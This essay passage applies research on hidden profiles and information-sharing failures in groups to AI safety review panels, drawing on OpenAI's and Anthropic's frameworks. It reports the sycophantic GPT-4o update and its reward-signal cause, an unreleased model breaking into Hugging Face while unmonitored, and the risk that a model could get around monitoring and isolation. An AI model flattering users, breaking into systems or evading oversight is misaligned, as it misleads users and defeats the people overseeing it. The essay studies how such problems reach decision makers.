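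Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested how knowing other members' preferences affects the discussion that follows. In their first three experiments, participants worked alone and received partial information about candidates. In one task, which strategy+business describes in *Listen First, Comment Later*, they had to choose an airline pilot from four applicants. Some participants then saw invented preferences, supposedly from the other members of their group, before they read those members' information. According to figures in Nicholson and colleagues' study of group discussions, 61 per cent of participants who saw no preferences found the best candidate, compared with 28 per cent of those who saw them.

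A memory test suggested that people who knew the others' preferences had paid less attention to the facts. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ruled out two other explanations: that these participants had too much to take in, and that they were busy defending their own position. Learning the others' preferences was harmful even when one of the others favoured the best candidate.

In the fourth experiment, 180 students met face to face in groups of three. Among groups with a hidden profile, 7 per cent chose correctly if they began by exchanging preferences, and 40 per cent if they exchanged facts first. Members of the more successful groups also had preferences, but didn't know each other's while discussing the facts. A panel can therefore benefit from exchanging facts first even if its members arrive with opinions, although most of the groups that did so still chose wrongly.

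A vote also tells each member whether she is in the majority. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) put students in groups of four and gave each student a sheet about two applicants for a job at a travel agency. Each applicant had five good points and three bad ones. After the students picked one, the experimenters told some of them that two of the other three agreed, told others that all three disagreed, and told the rest nothing. Everyone then read three more sheets, which together made the rejected applicant the better choice.

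Only 22 per cent of the students who believed they were in the majority changed to the better applicant, compared with 53 per cent of those who knew nothing about the others' views and 56 per cent of those who believed they were alone in their preference. Some students in the last group may have changed to follow the majority, because the better applicant was also the one the other three supposedly preferred.

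This experiment also complicates the idea that people reject unwelcome facts. Overall, students did not significantly overrate new facts that suited their choice, although those in the majority did so more than those in the minority. The bias was stronger for facts they had read before choosing, but that bias may have helped cause their preference. For example, someone who thinks punctuality matters will rate it highly and so prefer the punctual applicant. Differences in how students rated the new facts explained only part of the majority's poor results.

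### Intensity and bias

*Group Decision-Making Under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (2007) concentrated on three ways a group can go wrong: members negotiate over their preferences too soon, discuss shared facts too much, and overvalue facts that are shared or that support their own preferences. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) proposed a more general model of how groups can make better decisions than their members could alone. The model separates how much members discuss and think about the information (intensity) from how one-sidedly they do it (bias).

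The four reviewers could therefore fail in four ways, even though the outcome would look the same from outside.

| Problem | What happens in the reviewers' meeting |
|---|---|
| Discussion lacks intensity | They stop after two of the four objections |
| Discussion is biased | They keep returning to the successful customer trial |
| Thinking lacks intensity | They read out all four objections, but nobody listens closely because everyone expects approval |
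| Thinking is biased | They listen closely, then explain each objection away |

The distinction is useful because a remedy for one problem may not help with another. A chair who gives every objection equal time can correct a biased discussion without making members think harder about what they hear. Telling them to concentrate might not help either if they use the extra effort to find faults in whatever they dislike.

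The problems can also make each other worse. In experiments, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003) found that people preferred to discuss, and to ask for, information that agreed with their preferences (*Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, in German). Early preferences may therefore reduce both the number of objections raised and their effect on those who hear them.

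### Whether saying a fact aloud is enough

If members' first choices cause poor decisions, bringing out more facts should not reliably improve those decisions. A 2006 experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues fits this prediction. In some groups of three, each member had to argue for a different candidate. These groups brought out more unshared facts than groups that talked freely, but they decided no better. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that the individual preference effect may explain this. Another possible reason is that the groups still brought out too few unshared facts. On the sampling account, a group can mention many more of them and still miss the few it needs.

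The strongest evidence against this view comes from an experiment by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes. Groups always chose the best candidate when members could bring their information sheets to the discussion, even though each sheet was misleading on its own. But every rating in the experiment had a fixed monetary value, so nobody could argue that an unwelcome rating should count for less.

A safety board has no fixed standard, like a price list, for comparing its options, so its members' first impressions can influence them more. A study by Rothmund and colleagues gives this some support. Students who were told that one applicant was demonstrably better showed less bias when rating new facts, but only if they didn't know what the others preferred. Their decisions did not improve.

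Both views can be right about different panels. Sharing the facts may be nearly enough when they have an agreed value. But when members must judge how much each fact matters, sharing is still necessary and may not change their initial views. Groups of AI models may be less likely to stick to their initial views, since they have decided well in experiments once they had all the facts.

### Opening with a vote or a recommendation

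Suppose the four reviewers begin with a show of hands. All four vote for release, and each learns that the others agree with her. Their votes all rest on the same three facts, though they look like four separate judgements. If a reviewer then mentions the problem with Swahili, her colleagues have less reason to listen than they did before the vote. Evidence from face-to-face groups suggests that the reviewers would do better to go through what each of them knows before anyone says which way she is leaning.

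The effect of a split vote is harder to predict. The results from people working alone suggest that one vote against release would not by itself restore the other reviewers' attention. The dissenting reviewer might also give way. In the travel agency experiment, students who thought they were outnumbered often changed their minds. They were right to do so because the experimenters had arranged for the majority to favour the better applicant, but in a hidden profile the majority is usually wrong.

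A circulated recommendation could have a stronger effect than a show of hands, because members may read it before they have formed a view, and it may come from someone senior to them. None of these experiments tested that, since participants learned the preferences of supposed equals, usually after making a choice themselves. A recommendation can also contain facts that members lack, so the panel's staff could send out the evidence first and withhold only the verdict until members have discussed the evidence.

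A private written vote before the meeting doesn't reveal what the others think, but members still have to choose based on partial information. It is unclear how much harm choosing early does. In the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues, people who made no early choice also received all three lists together, so the benefit may have come from seeing everything at once. A specialist who has spent a month testing a model for biological risks will probably have a leaning even if nobody asks her to write it down.

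The form of the evidence may matter as much as the timing of the vote. People did well in both Göttingen and Kent when they started with one complete list, but in Kent most failed with four separate lists, even when they had made no early choice. A board that receives one report from each specialist team is in a similar position to the people with four lists, especially if every report repeats the same test results. Merging the reports into a single list that states each finding once would let members see all the objections before they form a view.

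## The view that members hold back what they know

Panel members may also remember a fact, see that it matters and decide not to mention it. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero argued in 2004 that hidden-profile research had neglected this possibility. Researchers had assumed that members cooperate and that only limits such as poor memory hinder them. But people in real groups have their own goals, and choose what to say, to whom and how. Toma and Butera (2015), in *Cooperation Versus Competition Effects on Information Sharing and Use in Group Decision-Making*, give the example of a manager who hides information that supports a business plan because the plan would cost him money.

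Unshared information is the easiest to hide, since nobody else can reveal it. Suppose the reviewer who knows about the faulty monitoring software also leads the team that built it. If she says nothing, her colleagues will probably approve the chatbot, and nobody will be able to tell afterwards whether she kept quiet on purpose, forgot, or thought the fault was minor.

### Competing to be right first

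Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, tested whether rivalry makes people withhold facts. They put 90 psychology students at a French university into groups of three and asked them who had caused a road accident. All three members had the same 19 facts about four suspects, and each also had three clues that nobody else had. One member's clues pointed to Mr X, aged 53, but also showed that the culprit was driving a car, which ruled out the motorcyclist. Another member knew the culprit was under 30, and the third knew he was a man. Only Mr X's 17-year-old son fitted all the clues.

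The students kept their sheets during the discussion, and the sheets marked which facts the others also had, so neither forgetting nor confusion about who knew what could explain much. Half the groups had to reach a joint decision. In the other half, each student had to outdo the others by being the first to offer the best solution, though there was no prize. Toma and Butera then repeated the experiment with 84 students from various subjects.

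| Measure | First experiment, cooperating | First experiment, competing | Second experiment, cooperating | Second experiment, competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared facts as a percentage of all facts mentioned | 65 | 38 | 62 | 34 |
| Statements ruling out a suspect, average per group | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Groups in which all three members named the culprit | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
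| Groups in which at least one member did | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

Very little rivalry was enough to produce these differences. On a nine-point scale of how competitive the discussion had felt, the competing students gave average ratings of 2.0 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second.

Toma and Butera infer that members of competing groups selectively withheld their own clues, because these groups mentioned shared facts about as much as cooperating groups did. But the competing groups also had less time to talk, because the experimenters stopped the discussion as soon as one member was ready to answer. In the first experiment, competing groups talked for 131 seconds on average and cooperating groups for 216. The count of facts mentioned seems to include repetitions, since cooperating groups averaged more than two mentions for every unshared clue. If so, cooperating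 groups mentioned unshared clues about six times a minute and competing groups about five times. The difference was larger for shared facts, which competing groups mentioned about twice as often per minute as cooperating groups did. Some members who appeared to withhold clues may therefore have run out of time to mention them.

The cooperating groups used their extra time well. Someone in these groups also typically proposed the eventual answer after about 131 seconds, but the group then kept talking for nearly a minute and a half, mostly, it seems, to clarify things.

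Withholding information may not explain the competing groups' poor decisions. When Toma and Butera analysed both measures together, the number of statements ruling out a suspect predicted success, but the proportion of unshared facts did not. They conclude that using information matters more than sharing it. However, the two measures overlap. A student who says that Mrs Y can't be the culprit because the culprit was a man is both sharing a clue and ruling out a suspect. With only about 30 groups in each experiment, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

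In the second experiment, students also reported afterwards how much they had distrusted the others, and their answers statistically accounted for both the withholding and the reluctance to rule out suspects. Part of this link comes from the questionnaire itself, because one of its three questions asked whether the student had hesitated to pass on information. Students may also have become suspicious because their partners were evasive, in which case the withholding would have caused the distrust.

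Rivalry also affects how people judge what others tell them. In their 2015 review, Toma and Butera describe an experiment in which people made a choice and then rated their own information and other members'. People told to compete valued their own information above everyone else's and kept their wrong decisions. The people told to cooperate gave facts that contradicted their choice as much credit as their own facts, and they moved towards better decisions.

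The review's most worrying result for a board of specialists comes from a hidden-profile experiment in which the researchers declared some members to be experts. Competing members who had been declared experts mentioned and repeated even less unshared information than competing members who had not. They also tended to belittle the others' competence, which explained part of the effect. Being declared an expert helped people share information only when they were cooperating.

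### Withholding when there is nothing to forget

Ordinary hidden-profile experiments are poorly suited to detecting deliberate silence. If a member says she left out a fact because it seemed unimportant, she may be making an excuse or telling the truth. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010), in *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do when sharing*, designed an information pooling game in which a member could not sincerely think a fact was unimportant.

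In the game described in *Information sharing as strategic behaviour* (Bălău and Utz, 2016), each player has 12 pieces of information, six private and six public, and half of the 12 are labelled "important". Players see only a number and labels such as "important" and "private", not the content, so they have nothing to misjudge or misremember. They also know how many pieces the group needs, which gives them an idea of a fair contribution.

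In the cover story, players had to learn where and when celebrities would appear so they could photograph them. The experimenters rewarded some players for the number of photographs the whole group took, and others for their own photographs alone. Across three experiments, Steinel and colleagues found that cooperative players honestly revealed private, important information, while self-interested players concealed it or lied about it. Self-interested players were more willing to share what was public or unimportant, which let them look helpful while giving up little.

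This is better evidence of deliberate withholding than the road accident experiments provide, and it shows that changing the rewards is enough to cause it. It is less informative about how often withholding happens on real panels. Players knew from the labels exactly what their information was worth, whereas a red teamer may not know whether an odd answer from a chatbot is a serious fault or a fluke. People may also lie more readily about a numbered card in a game than about a danger to the public.

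Bălău and Utz tested the idea with real content. In the first of their two experiments, 125 university students received facts about the theft of the Mona Lisa and could pass them on to two supposed partners over a computer network. Across both experiments, people shared more private information when the computer laid the facts out for them than when they had to open folders to find them, especially if they were cooperative. Bălău and Utz had expected the difference partly because people may feel that a fact they worked to find belongs to them. A tester who has spent weeks finding a fault in a model could feel the same way, and might therefore be slower to share it.

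### What members gain by saying familiar things

Even members who aren't rivals can prefer familiar facts. Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman, in *Mutual Enhancement* (1999), found that people judge one another more favourably when they mention information that both already have. The first of their three experiments linked this effect to partners exchanging the same pieces of information. In the second, the effect did not depend on how much people liked their partners or thought their partners agreed with them.

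The reason may be that hearing a familiar fact from someone else reassures people that they were right to think it mattered. *A social validation explanation for mutual enhancement* (Wittenbaum and Bowman, 2004) tested this explanation in two experiments. In one, pairs of people read and discussed either shared or unshared information.

*The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication* (Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2014) offers a different explanation, that listeners think better of speakers who mention facts supporting the listeners' own preferences. A hidden profile makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, because the shared facts usually support the option that members already like. When one of the four reviewers brings up the successful customer trial, she tells her colleagues something they already know and want to hear, while the reviewer who brings up the leaked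 address tells them something they neither know nor want to hear.

The explanations imply different reactions to new facts on a divided panel. If people like familiar facts, raising anything new will be uncomfortable, but if they like support for their views, those who already favour an option should welcome a new fact that supports it.

These experiments measured how people judge a speaker. They don't show that speakers anticipate this judgement and choose their facts accordingly, and the extra talk about shared facts could also be the result of chance.

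How a group reacts to unique knowledge also depends on who shares it. In research on groups whose members had different roles, contributing unique knowledge improved the standing of socially isolated members but lowered that of well-connected ones. The isolated members also participated more in the discussion and emphasised more of what only they knew, and the connected members paid more attention to unique knowledge from an isolated colleague than from each other. An outside evaluator who joins a board of long-standing colleagues may therefore find it easier than they do to raise an awkward finding.

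In the same research, members whom others saw as experts did not emphasise their own unique knowledge more than non-experts did, but they were more likely to emphasise shared knowledge and others' unique contributions. An expert could therefore help a panel by drawing attention to what other people have noticed, even if she is no more forthcoming herself. Formal rank seems to have a different effect, since Larson and colleagues found in the 1990s that high-status members mentioned more unshared information than low-status ones.

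Members may also worry about how they look to outsiders. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2015) models committee members who care about their careers and each receive private information of varying accuracy. In the model, these career concerns affect members' behaviour differently depending on how transparent the committee is. Publishing who said what might make a safety board's members more accountable but also less willing to voice a suspicion that could turn out to be wrong.

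### Why motives cannot explain everything

Groups also fail when nobody has a reason to hide anything, as Lightle and colleagues' paid groups did when they worked from memory. The size of the sampling bias also counts against the motive view. If members of ordinary laboratory groups were hiding unshared facts, the bias should be larger than chance alone would produce. It is about half that size, according to a 2010 meta-analysis by Reimer, Reimer and Czienskowski that Toma and Butera cite. Some members may still have withheld facts while others made a special effort to bring up new ones, but widespread concealment seems unlikely in those groups.

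The cooperating students in the road accident experiments received much the same instruction as groups in older studies, to reach a decision together, but they succeeded far more often. This is most likely because each student's sheet showed which facts only that student had, and because the combined clues left only one possible culprit. Those groups probably needed goodwill to do well, but the older groups did not obviously lack it and usually failed.

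Holding back can still add to the losses caused by chance forgetting. Suppose a member remembers a relevant fact with probability *r* and, if she remembers it, is willing to mention it with probability *w*. She then brings it up with probability *rw*. If each of the four reviewers has a 90 per cent chance of remembering her objection and is always willing to speak, all four objections come up in 66 per cent of meetings. If each is willing to speak only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of each objection coming up falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, and all four come up in only 27 per cent of meetings.

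The same reluctance has almost no effect on whether the facts in favour of release come up. Each still has a better than 99 per cent chance of being mentioned, because any of the four reviewers can mention it. If members are a little reticent about everything, the facts the panel misses will therefore be mostly unshared ones, even though no member is more reluctant to mention those than any others.

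### Silence and rejection at AI companies

Some staff at AI companies reportedly distrust the people they work for. In *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the implications feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

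An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed the company, and cited a delay in training a recent model.

This kind of distrust was associated with withholding knowledge among the French students, but the Axios report isn't evidence that members of any review panel kept quiet. It describes open debate inside the companies about whether to release new models, or even train them. The employees mainly complain about what executives will do with the warnings. They distrust people who can overrule them, rather than equals who might beat them to an answer, as the French students did.

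A company can make a risky release because nobody on the panel mentioned the problem, or because somebody did and the people in charge decided to release anyway. Only the first is a failure to pool information. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is closer to the second, since some testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off. Encouraging people to speak up would not have helped much in a case like that.

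An organisation could tell whether a concern went unspoken or was raised and discounted by asking members to write down their concerns before a meeting and comparing the notes with the minutes. If a concern is in the notes but missing from the minutes, the member forgot it, ran out of time or decided not to raise it. If it is in both and the release went ahead, the organisation can ask why the panel or the executives gave it so little weight. Members who expect trouble for raising a concern may also leave it out of their notes.

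Anonymous reporting may ease members' fear of speaking, but it helps less in a hidden profile, where some facts are known to only one member. If only one reviewer has tested the chatbot in Swahili, the others will know who wrote an unsigned note about Swahili. Anonymity protects members better when several of them know the same fact, but such a fact is also more likely to come up without anonymity. A member who is the only one to know something needs some assurance that speaking will not count against her.

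People may also stay silent because their earlier concerns were rejected. A tester who raises a concern and sees the company release the model anyway may see no point in raising the next one. The minutes of the next meeting will then show no objection, and the executives may believe that nobody had any.

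## Whether panels that review AI face hidden profiles

Experimenters create hidden profiles on purpose, but nobody arranges the evidence about a new AI model that way, so a sceptic can reasonably doubt that the laboratory results apply to a professional review.

### The sceptics' case

Many real decisions may have a manifest profile, in which each member's own facts already point to the best option. *Group Decision-Making Under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* explains that a group can then choose well even if its exchange of facts is biased, because a simple vote would give the right answer. Poor pooling of facts therefore does damage only when the profile is hidden. Siebe (2024), in *Modelling the prevalence of hidden profiles with complex argument structures*, knew of no study of how common hidden profiles are in natural decisions.

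The harm from poor pooling depends heavily on how often a panel faces hidden profiles. At the success rates of the 1985 groups (83 per cent with full information, 18 per cent without), poor pooling would spoil about 3 in every 100 of a review panel's decisions if one decision in 20 were a hidden profile, and about 22 if one in three were.

Hidden profiles would be very rare if chance alone determined who knew what. Suppose each of the four reviewers in the chatbot example has an even chance of knowing each of the seven facts, whatever the others know. Each reviewer then has a 29/128 chance, or about 23 per cent, of knowing more points for release than against it. All four lean towards release in about one case in 380.

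Professional panels also have advantages that the students lacked. Their members can bring files to the meeting, usually know who specialises in what, and can adjourn to ask for another test. Lightle and colleagues' students and the cooperating French groups did well when they could keep their information sheets. On this view, the usual experiment shows how people perform without the tools that professionals rely on.

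The argument from chance assumes that favourable and unfavourable facts spread in the same way, and they may not. Suppose all four reviewers know the three favourable facts because a launch summary lists them, while each of the four objections reaches one reviewer at random. A reviewer stops leaning towards release only if she receives at least three of the objections, so all four arrive in favour of release in 80 per cent of cases. Whether AI panels often face hidden profiles depends largely on whether good news about a model reaches more people inside a company than bad news does.

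### Doctors diagnosing patients

Teams of doctors are a better comparison for a review panel than students electing a president, because doctors have trained for the task and a diagnosis can be right or wrong. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases. They gave some of the information about each case to all three members and divided the rest among them. Like the students, the physicians were more likely to discuss shared information than information only one of them had, and they brought it up earlier.

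A second paper with the same main title, *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), reports the same pattern. It also reports that pooling unshared information made the teams' diagnoses more accurate overall, while pooling shared information did not. Repeating facts already mentioned made no difference to accuracy.

Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, studied 24 teams, each made up of a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. The members separately watched different versions of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. Some facts appeared on all three tapes and others on only one. In half the cases, the correct diagnosis depended on facts from a single tape. The teams mentioned shared facts significantly more often than unshared ones. They also gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often in the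 cases that depended on unshared facts than in the control cases.

More experience did not clearly help. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of research on doctors' joint decisions, reports that participants' experience had no significant effect on their accuracy in this experiment. *Group Decision-Making Under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* covers a wider range of tasks, including business, personnel and criminal cases. The participants included students as well as junior and senior practitioners, and groups without special help mostly solved between 0 and 30 per cent of hidden profiles.

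This is good evidence against the idea that professional training is enough to make people pool what they know, but it only partly answers the sceptics. The three medical papers come from one research group and use similar designs, so they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. The teams in the 2000 experiment had not worked together before. Above all, the experimenters still decided who would see what, so the results can't show how often a real medical team needs a fact that only one member has.

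Such facts exist in real clinical meetings. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on group decisions in paediatric cardiology, gives the example of the patient's current wellbeing, which only one person in the meeting may know. A written file doesn't solve this problem if the patient's condition has changed since the last update. AI review has a similar gap whenever testers keep working after the deadline for their report.

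### Good news that becomes bad news in combination

In the chatbot example, facts are points to add up, but some facts change their meaning when combined. Siebe gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who both think Charlotte would make a good PhD supervisor. Alice knows Charlotte is dean of her faculty, which suggests that colleagues trust her. Bob knows she publishes a great deal, which suggests she is competent. Someone who knew both facts would suspect that Charlotte has no time for another student.

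Siebe illustrates this with invented probabilities. Before anyone knows anything about Charlotte, the chance that she is a suitable supervisor is 42 per cent. Learning either fact alone raises it to 58 per cent, and learning both lowers it to 10 per cent. Alice and Bob therefore face a hidden profile even though they have no information in common.

To see how easily hidden profiles could arise, Siebe generated random networks of related facts and divided the facts among simulated group members. Many of the networks could produce hidden profiles, even when no two members had any facts in common. Random networks can't show how often this happens in real decisions. Siebe's preliminary results also suggested that the simulated groups could solve these problems even if members mentioned only facts that supported their current preference. But the simulated members understood perfectly what each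 new fact implied, and people on a panel may not.

A version of the Charlotte problem also arises in AI safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company assesses severe risks from its models, treats skill at cyberattacks and the ability to act for long periods without direction as separate capabilities. A model with both might get around the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI uses to control all the other risks. A specialist who looked at only one ability could underestimate the danger. OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour once the model reaches a high level in any tracked area, which makes somebody consider the abilities together.

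### What reaches a safety board

Because a safety board works mainly from other people's reports, most of what a tester noticed can reach the board only if somebody thought it worth including. Many of the red teamers whom Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed were new to the work, so they may not always have recognised which observations were worth including.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks, and compile the results and any noteworthy observations into a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work, what risk remains and where the information is limited. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

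The group can request several kinds of deeper investigation, including red teaming by human experts. If the automated results stay below the warning levels that OpenAI set in advance, the group may conclude that the model lacks dangerous capabilities and recommend no further action, possibly without hearing much from people who have spent time with the model.

If nobody wrote an objection down and the tester who knows it isn't at the meeting, it can't come up, however well the board runs its discussion. Strictly speaking, the company faces a hidden profile here but the board doesn't, because no board member knows the objection. Getting board members to talk more openly would therefore not solve it.

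Summaries can lose rare facts much as discussions do. Suppose a tester has an 80 per cent chance of writing down an odd result, her team leader has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it in the team's summary, and the person who compiles the final report has an 80 per cent chance of including it. The probability that the result reaches the board is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. If four teams each notice the same good result and each version has the same chance of getting through, the board has about a 94 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The board is therefore more likely to see the good result, even if nobody favours good news.

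A sceptic could argue that safety reports are mainly about what is wrong with a model, so the bad news may be what everyone on a safety board shares. OpenAI's recent experience gives this some support. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. A serious finding had reached the people in charge, and they acted on it. But OpenAI had defined this risk in advance and had tests for it. A tester's vague suspicion about something that no test measures is much less likely to reach the people in charge.

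### Who decides, and who records disagreement

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a member who knows something important has to persuade the chair. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

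The group only advises. The chief executive, or a designee, decides whether to release a model and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board of directors can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. The framework doesn't require the group to record which members disagreed or why. If the biology specialist objects and the chair recommends release anyway, the executives could receive the same recommendation they would from a unanimous group.

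The medical research suggests that a chair can help or hinder a panel. Team leaders asked more questions than other members and repeated more of the shared information. They also repeated unshared information at an increasing rate over time, which Larson and colleagues interpret as leaders managing the flow of information. A chair who repeats unshared information could keep an unusual finding in the discussion after the person who found it has stopped talking.

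OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, offers another place to record doubts. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The company draws on the advisory group's recommendations and, where available and appropriate, on outside experts. A member of the group who expects a safeguard to fail in long conversations could ask OpenAI to list that as one of the conditions, even if she can't persuade the others to delay the release.

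These arrangements were changing in late 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company thought the *Preparedness Framework* no longer suited its newest systems, although it was still applying the framework to Astra two weeks later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. A fact missed in the first review could still come up in the second, provided the second panel doesn't simply rely on the first one's conclusion.

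It is less clear what has happened to the specialists who supply the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the specialists did move into separate teams, they probably have fewer chances to hear about one another's findings.

OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors inside the company cover discussions with employees and a way to settle disputes. Assessors who can talk to staff may learn things that never made it into a report, but how much they will learn is uncertain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

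Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used similar documents. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its two kinds of report paralleled those in Anthropic's equivalent rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework and commitments to outside audits, but urged it to reverse changes in version 3.0 of the policy that weakened its commitments to pause. Audits may reveal facts that staff missed or left out, and a weaker commitment to pause leaves more to the judgement of the people who weigh those facts.

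### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what people in the company knew before the release.

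Automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Internal experts also talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the impressions of a few testers, and it launched the update.

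By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The table sorts the evidence by what happened to it before the launch.

| Evidence | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Trial users seemed to like the update | The decision makers knew this and relied on it |
| The model's behaviour felt slightly off | Some expert testers said so, and the decision makers gave it less weight |
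| GPT-4o carried a risk of sycophancy | Staff had discussed this for a while, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it |
| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | Researchers were working on it, but it was not yet part of the deployment process |
| How sycophantic the update was | No test before the launch tracked it |

Only the testers' unease was clearly voiced and outweighed. The research on emotional reliance comes closest to unshared information, but OpenAI does not suggest that the researchers had noticed anything wrong with this update. A researcher who had read the testers' comments might have guessed why the model felt odd, though neither the comments nor the research would have been enough alone.

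The training changes behind the update resemble the Charlotte example. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. However, the company did test the finished model with all the changes in place, though without a test for sycophancy.

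The decision to launch may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers say that something feels off in 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Their comment would raise the chance of a serious fault from 5 to about 12 per cent, and the good results from trial users might lower it again. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so it had little experience of how reliable such impressions were. Still, a 12 per cent chance would have justified asking the testers what exactly felt wrong.

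OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. This should give a tester's objection more weight. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy, which researchers had been studying separately, to the deployment process.

The Safety Advisory Group probably had no part in the decision. The *Preparedness Framework* covers new frontier models, major changes to how people can use a model, and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. A personality change fits none of these, and OpenAI does not mention the group in its account of the launch. A board can't help with a release that nobody sends to it, however well its members pool their knowledge.

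### Telling four failures apart

After a bad release, people may say that the company "knew", which can mean several things. An investigator can separate these meanings by tracing how far each fact had spread within the company before the decision.

| Failure | What the records show | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew | No log, message or draft from before the decision contains the fact | More or different testing |
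| Someone knew and did not say | A tester's log or private notes contain the fact, but the panel's papers and minutes do not | Better reporting and pooling |
| Someone said it and the panel discounted it | The papers or minutes contain the fact, and the panel recommended release | A better way of weighing the evidence |
| Leaders overruled the panel | The panel advised against release because of the fact, and leaders released the model anyway | Limits on the power to overrule |

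The investigator needs dated records, because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. Her conclusion also depends on how precisely she defines the fact. Before the GPT-4o update launched, testers said that something felt off, and the decision makers discounted it. Perhaps nobody knew then that the update was sycophantic. "Something felt off" and "the update was sycophantic" are both accurate descriptions, but the first suggests listening more carefully to testers and the second suggests building a new test.

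Silence needs further investigation, whatever the motive, because a board member may have kept quiet in the meeting or a tester may have had no way to reach the board. Only the board member's silence is a failure of discussion. Logs and minutes can usually show which happened, since they record who had the fact and who attended.

New evidence can change how a case is classified. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model at the time. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. By his account, nobody knew what it was capable of, but if a message showed that an engineer had warned a colleague about the model beforehand, the case would belong in another row of the table.

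The classification also shows which reforms are relevant. The Future of Life Institute recommends ending leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would matter if leaders had rejected the group's advice, but OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch doesn't describe any panel that advised against launching. Recording dissent would help more when a panel discounts a member's warning, because executives could see that she disagreed and ask her why.

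Finding that someone knew an important fact and didn't mention it doesn't prove that there was a hidden profile, because the panel might have approved the release anyway. To find out, a company could recreate the full-information condition used in laboratory studies by giving everything that anyone knew by the date of the decision to new reviewers who had not heard what happened next. If most of them rejected the release, the panel's failure to share information would be a likely cause of the original mistake. If most approved it, the company should look at how its reviewers judge evidence, or accept that the decision was reasonable at the time.

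### Testing a real panel

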